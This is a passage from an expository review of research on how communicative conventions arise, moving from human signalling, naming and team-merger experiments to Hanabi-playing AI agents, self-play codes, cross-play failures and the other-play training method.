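In step 2, the movement literally shows only that the stick man went back and forth. It becomes an implicit cue because the partner knows what the player would normally have done. The early habit of going to red conveys nothing about the boxes, but it is useful because it makes departures from the habit noticeable.

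Scott-Phillips and colleagues tested this explanation with another 12 pairs. After each success, they removed the winning colour from both boxes for the next round, so going to the same colour could never work twice in a row. Any of the finished codes from the first version would still have worked, but only two pairs developed one. Across both versions, 17 pairs included a player who apparently tried to signal by repeating a movement. The partner caught on in all six pairs with a default colour, but in only three of the 11 without one.

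Players chose red first more often than chance, which Scott-Phillips and colleagues attribute to a human perceptual bias towards red. Red was at most a weak focal point, since only three of the six pairs with a default colour chose red. Pairs also needed a way to reply, because a player who signalled "blue" could not know whether the partner had blue. The earlier a pair began to answer one proposed colour with another, the longer its best run tended to be. In a related game in *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication* (2022), one player was the teacher, and players again developed shared signs through movement.

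### Reasoning to a convention

These codes took practice, so the players could have learned much of them by trial and error. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) tested whether people could change the meaning of a signal without practice. A sender saw the contents of three boxes, each holding either a banana or a scorpion, and could place white tokens on them. A receiver saw the tokens and chose which boxes to open, using one axe per box. Both wanted to find as many bananas as possible and avoid the scorpions. Shadows on the ground showed both players how many bananas there were, unless a wall blocked the receiver's view.

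Suppose three boxes hold two bananas and one scorpion. With two tokens, the sender can mark both bananas. With only one token, marking a banana reveals only one of them, so it is better to mark the scorpion if the receiver understands to open the other two boxes. For this to work, the receiver must also know that there are two bananas and have two axes to open both boxes.

In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 rounds with a new random partner each time. In the second, 16 senders and 16 receivers took part on different days, and none of them learned how their choices turned out. The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas.

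| What the players had | Live play | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes, shadows visible | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes, shadows visible | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, shadows hidden from receiver | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe, shadows visible | 32% | 38% |

The same token could mean "open this box" in one round and "avoid this box" in another. In live play, the reversed meaning was the most common choice in the first round that called for it. An urn learner would need a separate urn for each situation and practice in all of them. Misyak and colleagues conclude that people infer which convention makes the most sense given what both players know.

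The effect was weaker in the second experiment, which gave players no feedback. Receivers opened the two unmarked boxes in only 45 per cent of the rounds that called for it, and did not follow the reversed meaning significantly more often than with one axe. Feedback may have helped the players in the first experiment, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Reasoning helps most when one convention is better than the others. With one token and one axe, a pair can get a banana equally well if the sender marks a banana and the receiver opens that box, or if the sender marks the scorpion and the receiver opens either of the other boxes. Senders in live play marked a banana 68 per cent of the time and the scorpion 32 per cent. If receivers had interpreted the token each way in the same proportions, independently of the sender, the pair would have followed the same convention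 in only 56 per cent of rounds. People can also find one of two equally good codes much more natural than the other. With two tokens, nearly everyone marked the bananas, although a sender could have placed one token on the scorpion and left the other unused.

### When teams with different codes merge

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), the economists Weber and Camerer tested what happens when people who have developed separate codes have to work together. Participants could talk freely, but they earned less the longer they took, so they had a reason to be brief.

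In each of 11 sessions, two pairs of students worked separately with the same 16 photographs of offices. In every round, one student in each pair acted as manager and described eight of the pictures so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in the right order. They swapped roles after each round. Each earned a dollar minus a third of a cent for every second they took.

One pair at first described a picture in several sentences, mentioning two men in ties, a woman with short blond hair, and computers showing what looked like PowerPoint charts. After a few rounds they said only "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". One pair named a picture after a professor whose class they both took, because someone in the picture looked like him. The average time for a round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 95 in round 10 and 48 in round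 20.

Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs, choosing one at random to take over the other. One member of the acquiring pair became the manager for ten more rounds, and the other stayed on as an employee. A member of the acquired pair joined them as a second employee, and the fourth person dropped out. The average time jumped to 130 seconds.

| Rounds | Average time |
|---|---|
| Last five before the merger | 52 seconds |
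| First five after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Last five after the merger | 61 seconds |

Times rose in all 11 sessions. In the first merged round, the new employees averaged 146 seconds. The employees who already knew the manager's code also slowed down, to 114 seconds, because they had to wait while the manager explained pictures to the newcomer. One manager spent almost a minute telling a new employee to look for coffee mugs in a picture that the employee knew as "cupboard in back". Five control groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so having a second employee did not by itself slow the work down.

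Before the merger, participants saw the earlier times of both pairs and predicted the average for the ten merged rounds. Their mean prediction was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic.

The participants then partly blamed each other. On a nine-point scale of competence, employees who had changed teams gave their old partner 6.7 on average and their new manager 4.8. Employees who had stayed with their manager rated the manager at 7.3 and the newcomer at 6.2. Managers also rated the newcomer lower, but not by a statistically significant amount. Managers and the employees who had stayed gave these lower ratings even though they recognized that the newcomer had the harder task. Since the pair that took over was chosen at random, there is no reason to think that the newcomers were less able on average.

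The merged teams were still much faster than beginners, partly because a manager whose shorthand failed could describe the picture in full. Players with only a light bulb or a few Hanabi hints cannot do this, so a clash of codes could harm them more. Some participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds. Weber and Camerer suggest testing such remedies but did not test them.

### One name for a whole population

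A population could avoid such clashes if all its members came to use the same code. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, studied whether this can happen when people only try to agree with one partner at a time. They used a naming game, which researchers have since run with language models too. In each round, the computer pairs up players, shows them a picture of a face, and asks both to name it at the same time. Players earn money if the names match and lose some if they don't. Each player then sees the partner's choice and moves on to another partner. The face stays the same throughout. Players don't know how many people are playing, and they get no reward for wider agreement.

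Centola and Baronchelli varied who could meet whom. In one version, 24 players were arranged in a ring and met only the four people nearest to them. In another, each player met only four people, who could be anywhere in the group. In the third, anyone could meet anyone.

On the ring, some groups reached a success rate of 50 per cent by round 4, sooner than the groups that mixed freely. But neighbouring clusters of players settled on different names, and success rates were no higher than 75 per cent after 25 rounds. The groups in which each player had four random neighbours also split into competing clusters. In both versions, an average of only about a third of the players used the most popular name.

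Players who could meet anyone failed more often at first, because they seldom met the same partner again and no cluster could establish its own name. But once a name became slightly more popular, it had an advantage throughout the group. In every trial, over 60 per cent of players were using the same name by round 12, and all of them were using it by some point between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 that mixed freely also settled on one name each time, and The Durango Herald reported that the effect was observed in a population of almost 100 in the study. These results support Skyrms's view that a convention can arise without a focal point or a plan, but only if people mix widely enough.

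In a later version of the game, Centola (2018) tested whether a committed minority could replace an established convention. Confederates of the experimenters kept entering an alternative name until the game ended (*Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*).

Separate populations may also differ less than theories of arbitrary conventions suggest. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) found that large groups with no contact came to sort unfamiliar things into similar categories. Isolated populations could still give the same categories different names, because a category has to fit the things in it, while almost any name will do for a face.

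## Hanabi until 2019 and the first self-taught agents

The marks, letters and movements in these experiments meant nothing until the players gave them meaning. A hint in Hanabi already has a literal meaning, but players can add to it by reasoning about why a partner chose one hint over another, agreeing on a code before the game, or practising together until a code develops. By 2019, programmers and researchers had built Hanabi agents that used each of these methods.

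### Working out why a partner gave a hint

Some invented numbers show how much a player can gain by asking why. Early in a game, Bob hears that a single card in his hand is red, and he can see no other red cards. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the literal information makes the card playable with probability 30 per cent. Suppose Bob also believes that Alice always points out such a card if it is playable, but does so only one time in ten if it isn't. The probability is then

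0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81 per cent

A hint picked at random would have left it at 30 per cent.

In Bard and colleagues' example with the red 1 and the yellow 1, there is a further reason to trust the hint. Another teammate holds a playable blue 1, so the player who said "red" passed up a useful hint about that card.

In the same position, a more advanced move called the finesse uses one hint to get two cards played. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Carol. Nobody has played a red card yet. Bob holds the red 1 and Carol holds the red 2.

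1. Alice tells Carol that she has a 2. It is the red 2, which is not yet playable.
2. Carol assumes that the hint is about a playable card. The only 2 that would fit at this point is the white one, so she takes her card for the white 2 and intends to play it.
3. Bob can see that Carol's card is red and that she is about to make a mistake. He asks himself why Alice would cause it.
4. The hint makes sense if Bob has the red 1 and can play it before Carol's turn. He plays the card he drew most recently, and it is the red 1.
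5. Carol plays her 2, which now fits.

Nobody has told Bob anything about his own cards. Bard and colleagues argue that players could work out the finesse without an established convention, as long as they assume everyone is trying to be helpful. But Bob also has to know which card to play, and the rule that he should play his newest one is a convention. If Bob doesn't realize he should play a card, Carol plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

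Bard and colleagues observe informally that even beginners hint at playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards they know only partly. Fukushima and Puphal have since measured how much people rely on such cues.

Programmers also wrote human-style conventions into Hanabi bots by hand. David Wu's FireFlower can build one hint on another. If Alice calls Bob's red 2 "red" when it is playable, Bob can infer what it is and call Alice's red 3 "red", expecting her to play it after he has played the 2. FireFlower also discards cards it knows are playable, to tell its partner that the partner has a copy. In the two-player tests that Bard and colleagues report, it averaged 22.56 points under strict scoring and got a perfect score in 52.6 per cent of games.

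Another bot, SmartBot, averaged 22.99. It keeps track of what every player knows, assuming they all follow SmartBot's rules. With a partner who follows other rules, it can rule out every possible colour and rank for one of its cards.

### Codes borrowed from hat puzzles

Players who can talk beforehand don't need to guess at intentions. Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, based a code for five players on a well-known puzzle. Five people each wear a red or blue hat, chosen at random. They see everyone's hat except their own, and must guess their own colours aloud, one after another.

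Random guessing would give 2.5 correct answers on average. But the first person can say "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats on the others, and "red" if they see an even number. This guess is right only half the time, but it tells the others whether that number is odd or even. Each of them can see all the counted hats except their own, so they can work out their own colour, which raises the average to 4.5.

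Hanabi players are in a similar position because they see every hand but their own. O'Dwyer (2018), in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi*, gives an example with four players. They have agreed that a colour hint means an even number of the hinter's teammates have a playable leftmost card, and a rank hint means an odd number do. Alice sees that Carol's and Dan's leftmost cards are playable and Bob's is not. That makes two, so she gives a colour hint. It doesn't matter which colour she names or to whom.

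Bob sees two playable cards, Carol's and Dan's. Two is already even, so his own card is not playable. Carol sees only one, Dan's, so hers must also be playable to make the total even. Dan reasons in the same way. From a single hint, each of the three has learned whether their own card is playable, in addition to the hint's literal content.

Cox and colleagues extended the code from two numbers to eight. Their recommendation strategy assigns every hand of four cards a number from 0 to 7 according to a fixed list of priorities. The numbers 0 to 3 recommend playing the first, second, third or fourth card, counting from the oldest, and 4 to 7 recommend discarding the same cards. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers of the other four hands and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to the left stands for a remainder of 0, 1,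 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7.

In their example, the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player to their left. Everyone else subtracts the numbers they can see from 6. The player whose hand is worth 2 sees 0, 4 and 0, gets 6 − 4 = 2, and knows to play the third card. The player whose hand is worth 4 sees 0, 0 and 2, gets 6 − 2 = 4, and knows to discard the first card.

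A choice among eight hints carries three bits. The code gives each of the four listeners three bits about their own hand, because each already knows a different part of the sum. A two-player game has only one listener, so this advantage disappears.

The code fails badly if the players have learned different versions of it. Suppose the player giving the hint uses colour hints for 0 to 3 and rank hints for 4 to 7, while the others do the opposite. To send a 6, this player gives a rank hint to the third player, and the others take it as a 2. All their results are then off by 4, which turns every "play" into "discard" and every "discard" into "play". Three of the four others will think they should discard a playable card, and the fourth will try to play a useless one.

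Cox and colleagues also designed a second code, the information strategy, in which the number describes a card instead of recommending an action. The players first use public information to work out which card in each hand is most likely to be playable, and which colours and ranks it could have. They divide these possibilities into eight groups, and the holder learns from the hint which group the card belongs to. In one example, a card could be any of 16 types. The first group contains three 1s that nobody needs any more, six groups contain a single type each, and the last contains the other seven. Unless the card is useless, a second hint about it always identifies it.

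In a million simulated five-player games, the recommendation strategy averaged 23.00 and the information strategy 24.68. For comparison, Cox and colleagues simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards and then followed a simple set of rules. The cheats averaged 24.87, and they wondered whether any legal strategy could do better. Bard and colleagues compared the bots available in 2019. With five players, HatBot, which uses the recommendation strategy, averaged 22.56. WTFWThat, Jeff Wu's version of the information strategy, averaged 24.89, slightly more than the cheats, and had a perfect score in 91.5 per cent of games. With two players, WTFWThat averaged only 19.45.

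### How practice turns an accident into a code

Learning agents have no human sense of what a hint is for and no agreed code. In self-play, they act more or less at random at first and gradually come to prefer actions that were followed by higher scores. A code can develop because each partner is learning from the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are at the start of a game. Fifteen of the 50 cards are 1s, so Bob's newest card is playable with probability 30 per cent. By pure accident, Alice says "red" 12 per cent of the time when it is playable and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. After hearing "red", the chance that the card is playable is

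0.3 × 0.12 / (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 34 per cent

Bob therefore does slightly better by playing his newest card after "red" than at other times, and during training he starts to do so more often. Saying "red" now tends to gain a point when the card is playable and lose a life when it isn't, so Alice learns to save it for when the card is playable. If she says it 50 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 5 per cent of the time otherwise, the chance that the card is playable after "red" rises to 81 per cent. This gives Bob more reason to play the card when he hears "red", which in turn gives Alice more reason to avoid saying it at other times. In the end "red" means "play your newest card", whatever colour that card is.

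If "blue" had been slightly more common at the start, it could have taken on this meaning instead. The urn learners settled on a code in much the same way. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) describes such rewards as amplifying lucky guesses into conventions. It also models agents that form conventions by statistical learning, starting from small differences in individual behavior.

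Codes can also build on other codes. Once both partners expect a player to play a card after a certain hint, that player can convey something by not playing it. Hu and colleagues (2021) suggest that this could signal an even more urgent action.

As in the simpler signalling games, partners can also get stuck ignoring signals or using a code that only partly works. Bard and colleagues point out that a signal's value depends on all the situations in which a player uses it, so an agent that tests one changed action at a time can misjudge the value of a better code.

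### The Bayesian Action Decoder

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to make this kind of learning easier by building the interpretation of actions into the agents. On each turn, the agents go through four steps.

1. All agents calculate the same probabilities for the hidden cards, using only what everybody at the table can see, such as hints, plays and discards. Foerster and colleagues call these probabilities the public belief.
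2. From the public belief, a neural network that all agents share produces an instruction for the player whose turn it is. The instruction gives an action for every hand that the partner might hold. It might be, for example, "say 'red' if your partner's newest card is playable, and discard otherwise".
3. The player looks at the partner's actual hand and does what the instruction says.
4. Everyone sees the action and rules out all hands for which the instruction would have led to a different one. The probabilities of the remaining hands go up in proportion, and this gives the new public belief.

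If the player says "red" in this example, the partner learns that the newest card is playable. If the player discards, the partner learns that it is not. The player may have wanted to discard anyway, in which case the second message takes no extra action.

A learning agent has to take some actions at random to find out whether they are any good, but its partner learns nothing from a random action. The Bayesian Action Decoder instead randomizes the whole instruction, using random numbers that both agents know. Both then know what the action would have been for every other hand, so the action is still informative when the instruction is an experiment.

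The exact calculation is impossible in Hanabi, because two players can start with about 62 trillion combinations of hands. Foerster and colleagues therefore treated the cards as nearly independent of each other and estimated the probabilities from samples of a few thousand hands.

After 16.3 billion steps of training, the best agent averaged 24.17 points playing with a copy of itself under partial scoring, and 23.92 under strict scoring. Both were two-player records at the time. Foerster and colleagues compared how well the agents could predict their hidden cards with and without step 4. They attribute about 40 per cent of the information about those cards to conventions, and the rest to literal hints and card counting.

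Some of the conventions are easy to recognize. When one agent said "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80 per cent of cases. After "white" or "blue", the partner discarded its newest card in over 25 per cent of cases. All of the highest-scoring agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours to get the partner to play its newest card. This saves many hints, because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn.

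Foerster and colleagues also asked Wu, who wrote FireFlower, to review some of the games. Wu found that the agent discarded its newest card by default, whereas people usually discard their oldest. A "green" hint that did not point to the newest card seemed to protect it from being discarded. The agents protected important cards so reliably that the partner could infer from almost any other action that its newest card was neither a 5 nor the last copy of its kind. Wu called the agent's play early in the game "really quite beautiful" but noticed small mistakes near the end. In one game, an agent wasted a turn on a hint that made its partner's beliefs less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4.

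Wu thought that most of the hints made sense, but the training did not guarantee this. It could have produced a code whose meanings changed with the turn number, for instance. Even a code that people can follow in hindsight would mislead a newcomer. Someone who discards the oldest card by habit would lose cards that this agent had not protected.

Step 4 also works only if the observer has the right instruction. The agents could read each other's actions so precisely because they used the same network and the same random numbers. If they had applied the same calculation to a stranger's actions, they would have ruled out hands that the stranger's partner might hold.

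### Random exploration and the Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a simpler way to keep signals clear during training. In a common training method, agents usually take the action they currently consider best, called the greedy action, but with a small probability ε they pick any action at random. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions.

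Suppose that "green" is Alice's greedy action exactly when Bob's newest card is in danger, which is the case in 2 per cent of positions. She then says "green" with probability 1 − ε + ε/20 when the card is in danger, and with probability ε/20 when it isn't. The table shows how sure Bob can be that the card is in danger after he hears the hint.

| Share of Alice's actions that are random | Chance that the card is in danger after "green" |
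|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 2% |

At an exploration rate of 10 per cent, the highest that Hu and Foerster used in Hanabi, about one in five of these warnings is a false alarm. Signals for common situations are affected much less. If the card were in danger in 30 per cent of positions, Bob could still be about 99 per cent sure that a warning was real. Random exploration therefore makes it especially hard to learn signals for rare situations, and in Hanabi some of these are important.

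The Simplified Action Decoder solves this by showing Bob, during training, both the action Alice takes, which may be random, and the greedy action she would otherwise have taken. The game continues from the action she takes. Bob uses the greedy action to learn what her deliberate choices mean while she explores. After training, Alice stops exploring, so the two actions are always the same and Bob no longer needs the extra information.

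Hu and Foerster first tested the idea in a small game in which two players each hold one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, which the second sees before acting. The players can always get 8 points without communicating, or 10 if the first player's action reveals their card. Over 100 runs, ordinary learners averaged about 9.5 points, and learners who also saw the greedy action averaged 9.97.

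In Hanabi, the benefit depended on the number of players. Hu and Foerster trained 13 agents of each kind. The extra information raised the average score only from 23.83 to 23.87 with two players, made no difference with three, and raised it from 21.18 to 22.06 with five. Even without the extra information, the best of their two-player agents scored slightly more than the Bayesian Action Decoder. Much of the progress therefore came from better training methods in general.

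The table shows how the main agents of the period scored under strict scoring when they played with copies of themselves. Each learning agent's score is from its best run.

| Agent | Source of its conventions | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | written by hand | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | written by hand | 22.56 | not tested |
| HatBot | hat code | not tested | 22.56 |
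| WTFWThat | hat code | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | learning | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent | learning | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | learning | 23.92 | not tested |
| Simplified Action Decoder | learning | 24.01 | 23.01 |

By the end of 2019, learning agents had the best scores with two players, but with five they still scored well below the hat code. Researchers at Facebook soon raised the two-player record to about 24.6 by combining the Simplified Action Decoder with a search through possible moves during the game.

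In the simplest form of this search, one player searches for better moves while the others follow a fixed strategy. It assumes that all players have agreed to this before the game starts, which Facebook AI (2019) considers completely safe because nobody in a cooperative game wants to deceive a partner. That holds for teammates who have agreed on the strategy, but an honest stranger may not know it. Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 that separately trained Simplified Action Decoder agents play very badly with each other.

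### What separate runs learned

Bard and colleagues had already found the same problem in other agents. They trained the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, 50 times for the two-player game, changing only the random numbers each time. About a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points. Others reached scores similar to one another with very different conventions.

In one run, a hint of any colour suggested that the partner should discard the fourth card. The partner's next action was this discard about four times in ten, compared with about one in ten across all actions. In another run, the agents used different colours to show which card to play. If a player from the second run is paired with one from the first, its colour hint to play a card may therefore cause a discard instead.

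The meaning of rank hints varied too. In the first of these runs, an agent that was told about its 1s then played its fifth card 64 per cent of the time, and one that was told about its 4s played its fourth card 55 per cent of the time. In other runs, agents used ranks to indicate other positions.

Bard and colleagues then took the ten best of these agents, added the best agent trained with another method, Rainbow, and tested each pair in 1,000 games. The agents averaged 20 points or more when they played with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some scored close to zero with every partner but themselves. The results were similar in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

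Strict scoring partly explains why the scores fell so far. A pair loses all its points on its third mistake, so moderately unreliable signals can ruin most games. If a pair tries to play 20 cards and each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the pair makes fewer than three mistakes in 68 per cent of games. With a 30 per cent chance of failure, that drops to 3.5 per cent. Bard and colleagues note that the scoring rule matters much more with unfamiliar partners than in self-play.

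None of the agents in this test could adapt to their partners. Bard and colleagues recommend that researchers let an agent watch ten games between its future partners before it joins them, but ACHA and Rainbow could not have used such examples. The test therefore shows how compatible the finished policies were, but leaves open whether a more flexible agent could have learned a partner's code.

They also paired ACHA with SmartBot, but SmartBot crashed in every game because ACHA made moves that SmartBot assumes nobody would make. When Bard and colleagues fixed the crashes in simple ways, the pairs scored zero. People can have similar trouble. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, a guide for online players, warns that a game is "doomed to fail" if people follow different conventions.

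### Rainbow agents with rule-based partners

Rainbow was an exception, because its separate runs learned nearly the same way of playing. Its agents mostly gave rank hints, which typically meant that the partner's newest card was playable. They gave colour hints a quarter to a third as often as ACHA did, and Bard and colleagues found no sign that particular colours had special meanings.

Bard and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Rainbow agents remember only the last action, which leaves far fewer possible codes. They also explore heavily at the start of training, when they lose nearly every game, so all of them may learn to expect a score close to zero from every action. Separate runs would then continue training from almost the same point.

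If these agents relied mainly on the literal content of hints, they might also play well with different kinds of partners. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, using five new Rainbow agents and seven simple bots that follow fixed rules. Two of the bots, one that moves at random and one that takes reckless risks, score close to zero with almost any partner. The averages below exclude them. The other five bots follow rules inspired by human play. They mostly play cards that are safe or likely to fit, point out playable cards, and discard cards they don't need.

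| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow agent with its own copy | 18.6 |
| Two different Rainbow agents | 18.8 |
| Rule-based bot with its own copy | 14.6 |
| Two different rule-based bots | 14.8 |
| Rainbow agent with rule-based bot | 5.9 |

The Rainbow agents did as well with each other as with copies of themselves, and so did the bots. But a Rainbow agent paired with a bot did much worse than either did with its own kind. Agreement between separate runs therefore doesn't show that agents can do without conventions, because the same training method may lead them all to the same ones.

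Canaan and colleagues did not examine the games to see which signals failed, but the differences between the bots suggest a possible explanation. Rainbow agents scored highest, about 8 points, with the two bots that play a card if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of fitting. They scored lower with bots that wait until they are certain. A Rainbow agent tends to hint at playable cards and may rely on its partner acting at once, while a cautious bot uses only the literal information and waits for a second hint.

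Training with the bots didn't solve the problem. Canaan and colleagues trained several new Rainbow agents with one bot each, and another with all seven in turn. The agent trained with all seven averaged 14.5 points with the five competent bots, about as much as the bots score among themselves. But it averaged only 5.6 with a copy of itself, and most of the agents trained with a single bot scored even lower with their own copies.

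The agent trained with a cautious bot called IGGI is an extreme case. It averaged 11 points with IGGI and 0.4 with itself. Canaan and colleagues suggest an explanation. IGGI prioritizes hints about playable cards, so the agent can learn to play any card it receives a hint about. But IGGI never plays a card until it is certain, so the agent can give misleading hints without penalty. When two copies of the agent play together, each gives careless hints and plays any card the other hints at.

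## Other-play and the problem of equivalent conventions, from 2020

In 2020, Hu and colleagues offered an explanation for why separately trained agents fail when they play together. Many games have symmetries, which are ways to relabel the actions, observations and states without changing the rules or payoffs. In Hanabi, for example, red and blue can be swapped throughout. But one pair of agents may learn to use red as the signal for "play your newest card", while another pair learns to use blue. Each pair has then broken the symmetry between the colours in its own way. Hu and colleagues designed a training method called other-play to prepare an agent for partners that have broken the symmetries differently.

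### The lever game

Two strangers in separate rooms each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. If every lever has a payoff of 1, they can only choose at random, and their average payoff is 1/10.

Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. Two strangers who go for the higher reward have to pick among nine levers that look alike, so they match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. If they both pull the only 0.9 lever instead, they get 0.9 every time, which is nine times the 0.1 they could expect when all ten levers gave 1.

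Lewis had noted that an option can be salient because it is uniquely bad, and the 0.9 lever is a mild example. Its payoff makes it stand out to both players because they know the rules, whereas Grand Central Station stands out only to people who know New York. The lever would be the right choice even if its payoff were 0.2, since that is still more than the 1/9 they could expect from choosing at random among the other nine.

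Self-play leads agents away from this solution because two agents that train together can agree on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 instead of 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained agents with both methods from 30 random starting points. The self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 with either kind of partner.

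The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the stranger reasons the same way. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that someone who expects to meet self-play agents should pick one of the other nine, because self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever. The agents' designers therefore still have to agree beforehand on a method of reasoning, though not on a particular lever.

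### A formal definition of symmetry

Let s be a state of the game, a the players' joint action and o an observation. A relabelling φ matches every state with exactly one state, and does the same for actions and observations. It is a symmetry if three equations always hold:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a). The relabelled action leads to the relabelled next state with the same probability as before.
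- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s). The reward stays the same.
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i). Player i makes the relabelled observation with the same probability as before.

In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours as the symmetries. Ranks are not interchangeable, because players must build each stack from 1 to 5.

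A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If τ is everything an agent has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) follows the rule

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

The policy φ(π) does under the new names what π does under the old ones. Suppose φ exchanges red and blue. If an agent using π says "red" to get the newest card played, an agent using φ(π) says "blue". A team scores the same whether both players use π or both use φ(π).

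In self-play, training looks for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). In other-play, it looks for the highest value of

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

The light-bulb game shows the difference. Swapping "cat" and "dog" is a symmetry of the game. A team that signals with the bulb scores 10 if the second player's labels stay the same and −10 if they are swapped, so its other-play score averages 0. A team that removes the wall scores 5 in both cases.

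### Why other-play suits designers without shared labels

Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's other-play score has a simple interpretation. The argument has three steps.

1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing. For any further symmetry ψ, J(π₁, φ(π₂)) is therefore equal to J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)), where ψφ means applying φ and then ψ.
2. Now choose ψ at random as well. For any given ψ, combining it with each symmetry in turn produces every symmetry exactly once, so ψφ is still equally likely to be any of them.
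3. The first player's relabelling ψ and the second player's relabelling ψφ are therefore two independent random draws.

The other-play score is the average reward two players would get if each independently applied a random relabelling to their policy. "Pull the third lever" becomes "pull one of the nine equal levers at random", which earns 1/9 on average, while "pull the 0.9 lever" stays the same and earns 0.9.

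Suppose several designers must prepare agents independently, without shared names for the game's actions and states. Each designer is as likely to produce one relabelled version of a policy as any other, so their agents will in effect play a random mixture of these versions. Other-play finds the mixture with the highest score. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is the best method the designers could agree on, and that no designer would gain by abandoning it alone.

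Other-play requires only a small change to self-play training. At the start of each Hanabi game, the program gives each agent its own random shuffle of the colours and translates between them. When Alice's network chooses "red", the hint in the actual game might be green, and Bob's network might receive it as yellow. The program also translates the cards, so the literal information in the hint remains correct. But Alice and Bob can't learn that red means "play your newest card", because Bob's network is equally likely to receive any of the five colours when Alice's network chooses red.

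### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, the best learning method for Hanabi at the time. They also tried an auxiliary task in which agents learn to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or neither as far as they know. For each combination of methods, they trained 12 agents with four network designs, and every pair of agents played 10,000 games.

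| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and hardly affected self-play. But the auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score by 15 points, although the task has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on literal information and on predictions they are confident about. Arbitrary colour codes are therefore an important cause of the failures, but other ways of making agents rely less on private codes can help as much.

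The original agents misunderstood each other. In one pairing, an agent named a particular colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play the second card. The most compatible other-play agent used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to keep a card or, combined with a later rank hint, to identify a card. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found its strategy easy to follow.

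Some private conventions survived. This agent's worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't affect because it treats all colours alike. Such differences in convention were more common among agents with larger networks. The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly.

Hu and colleagues also report methods that did not work. One was to train agents in levels, with each level learning to play with those below it. After five levels, the agents scored only 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play.

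### A test with 20 people

To see whether other-play also helps with human partners, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order, and knew nothing about how either worked. The researchers used each deck twice, once with each bot, and with a different person each time.

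| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games that ended with the loss of the third life | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which this bot's team scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The teams tied on the other two decks. If the bots were equally good, a result this favourable to other-play would happen about four times in 1,000. The other-play bot did about as well as an earlier bot hand-coded to play with people, which had averaged around 15.

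These averages use partial scoring, which let a team keep its points after losing its third life. Under strict scoring, 9 of the other-play bot's 20 games and 17 of the self-play bot's would score zero, so the averages could not exceed 13.75 and 3.75 even if every other game were perfect. The scoring rule doesn't change which bot did better, but the 15.75 average overstates how reliable the cooperation was.

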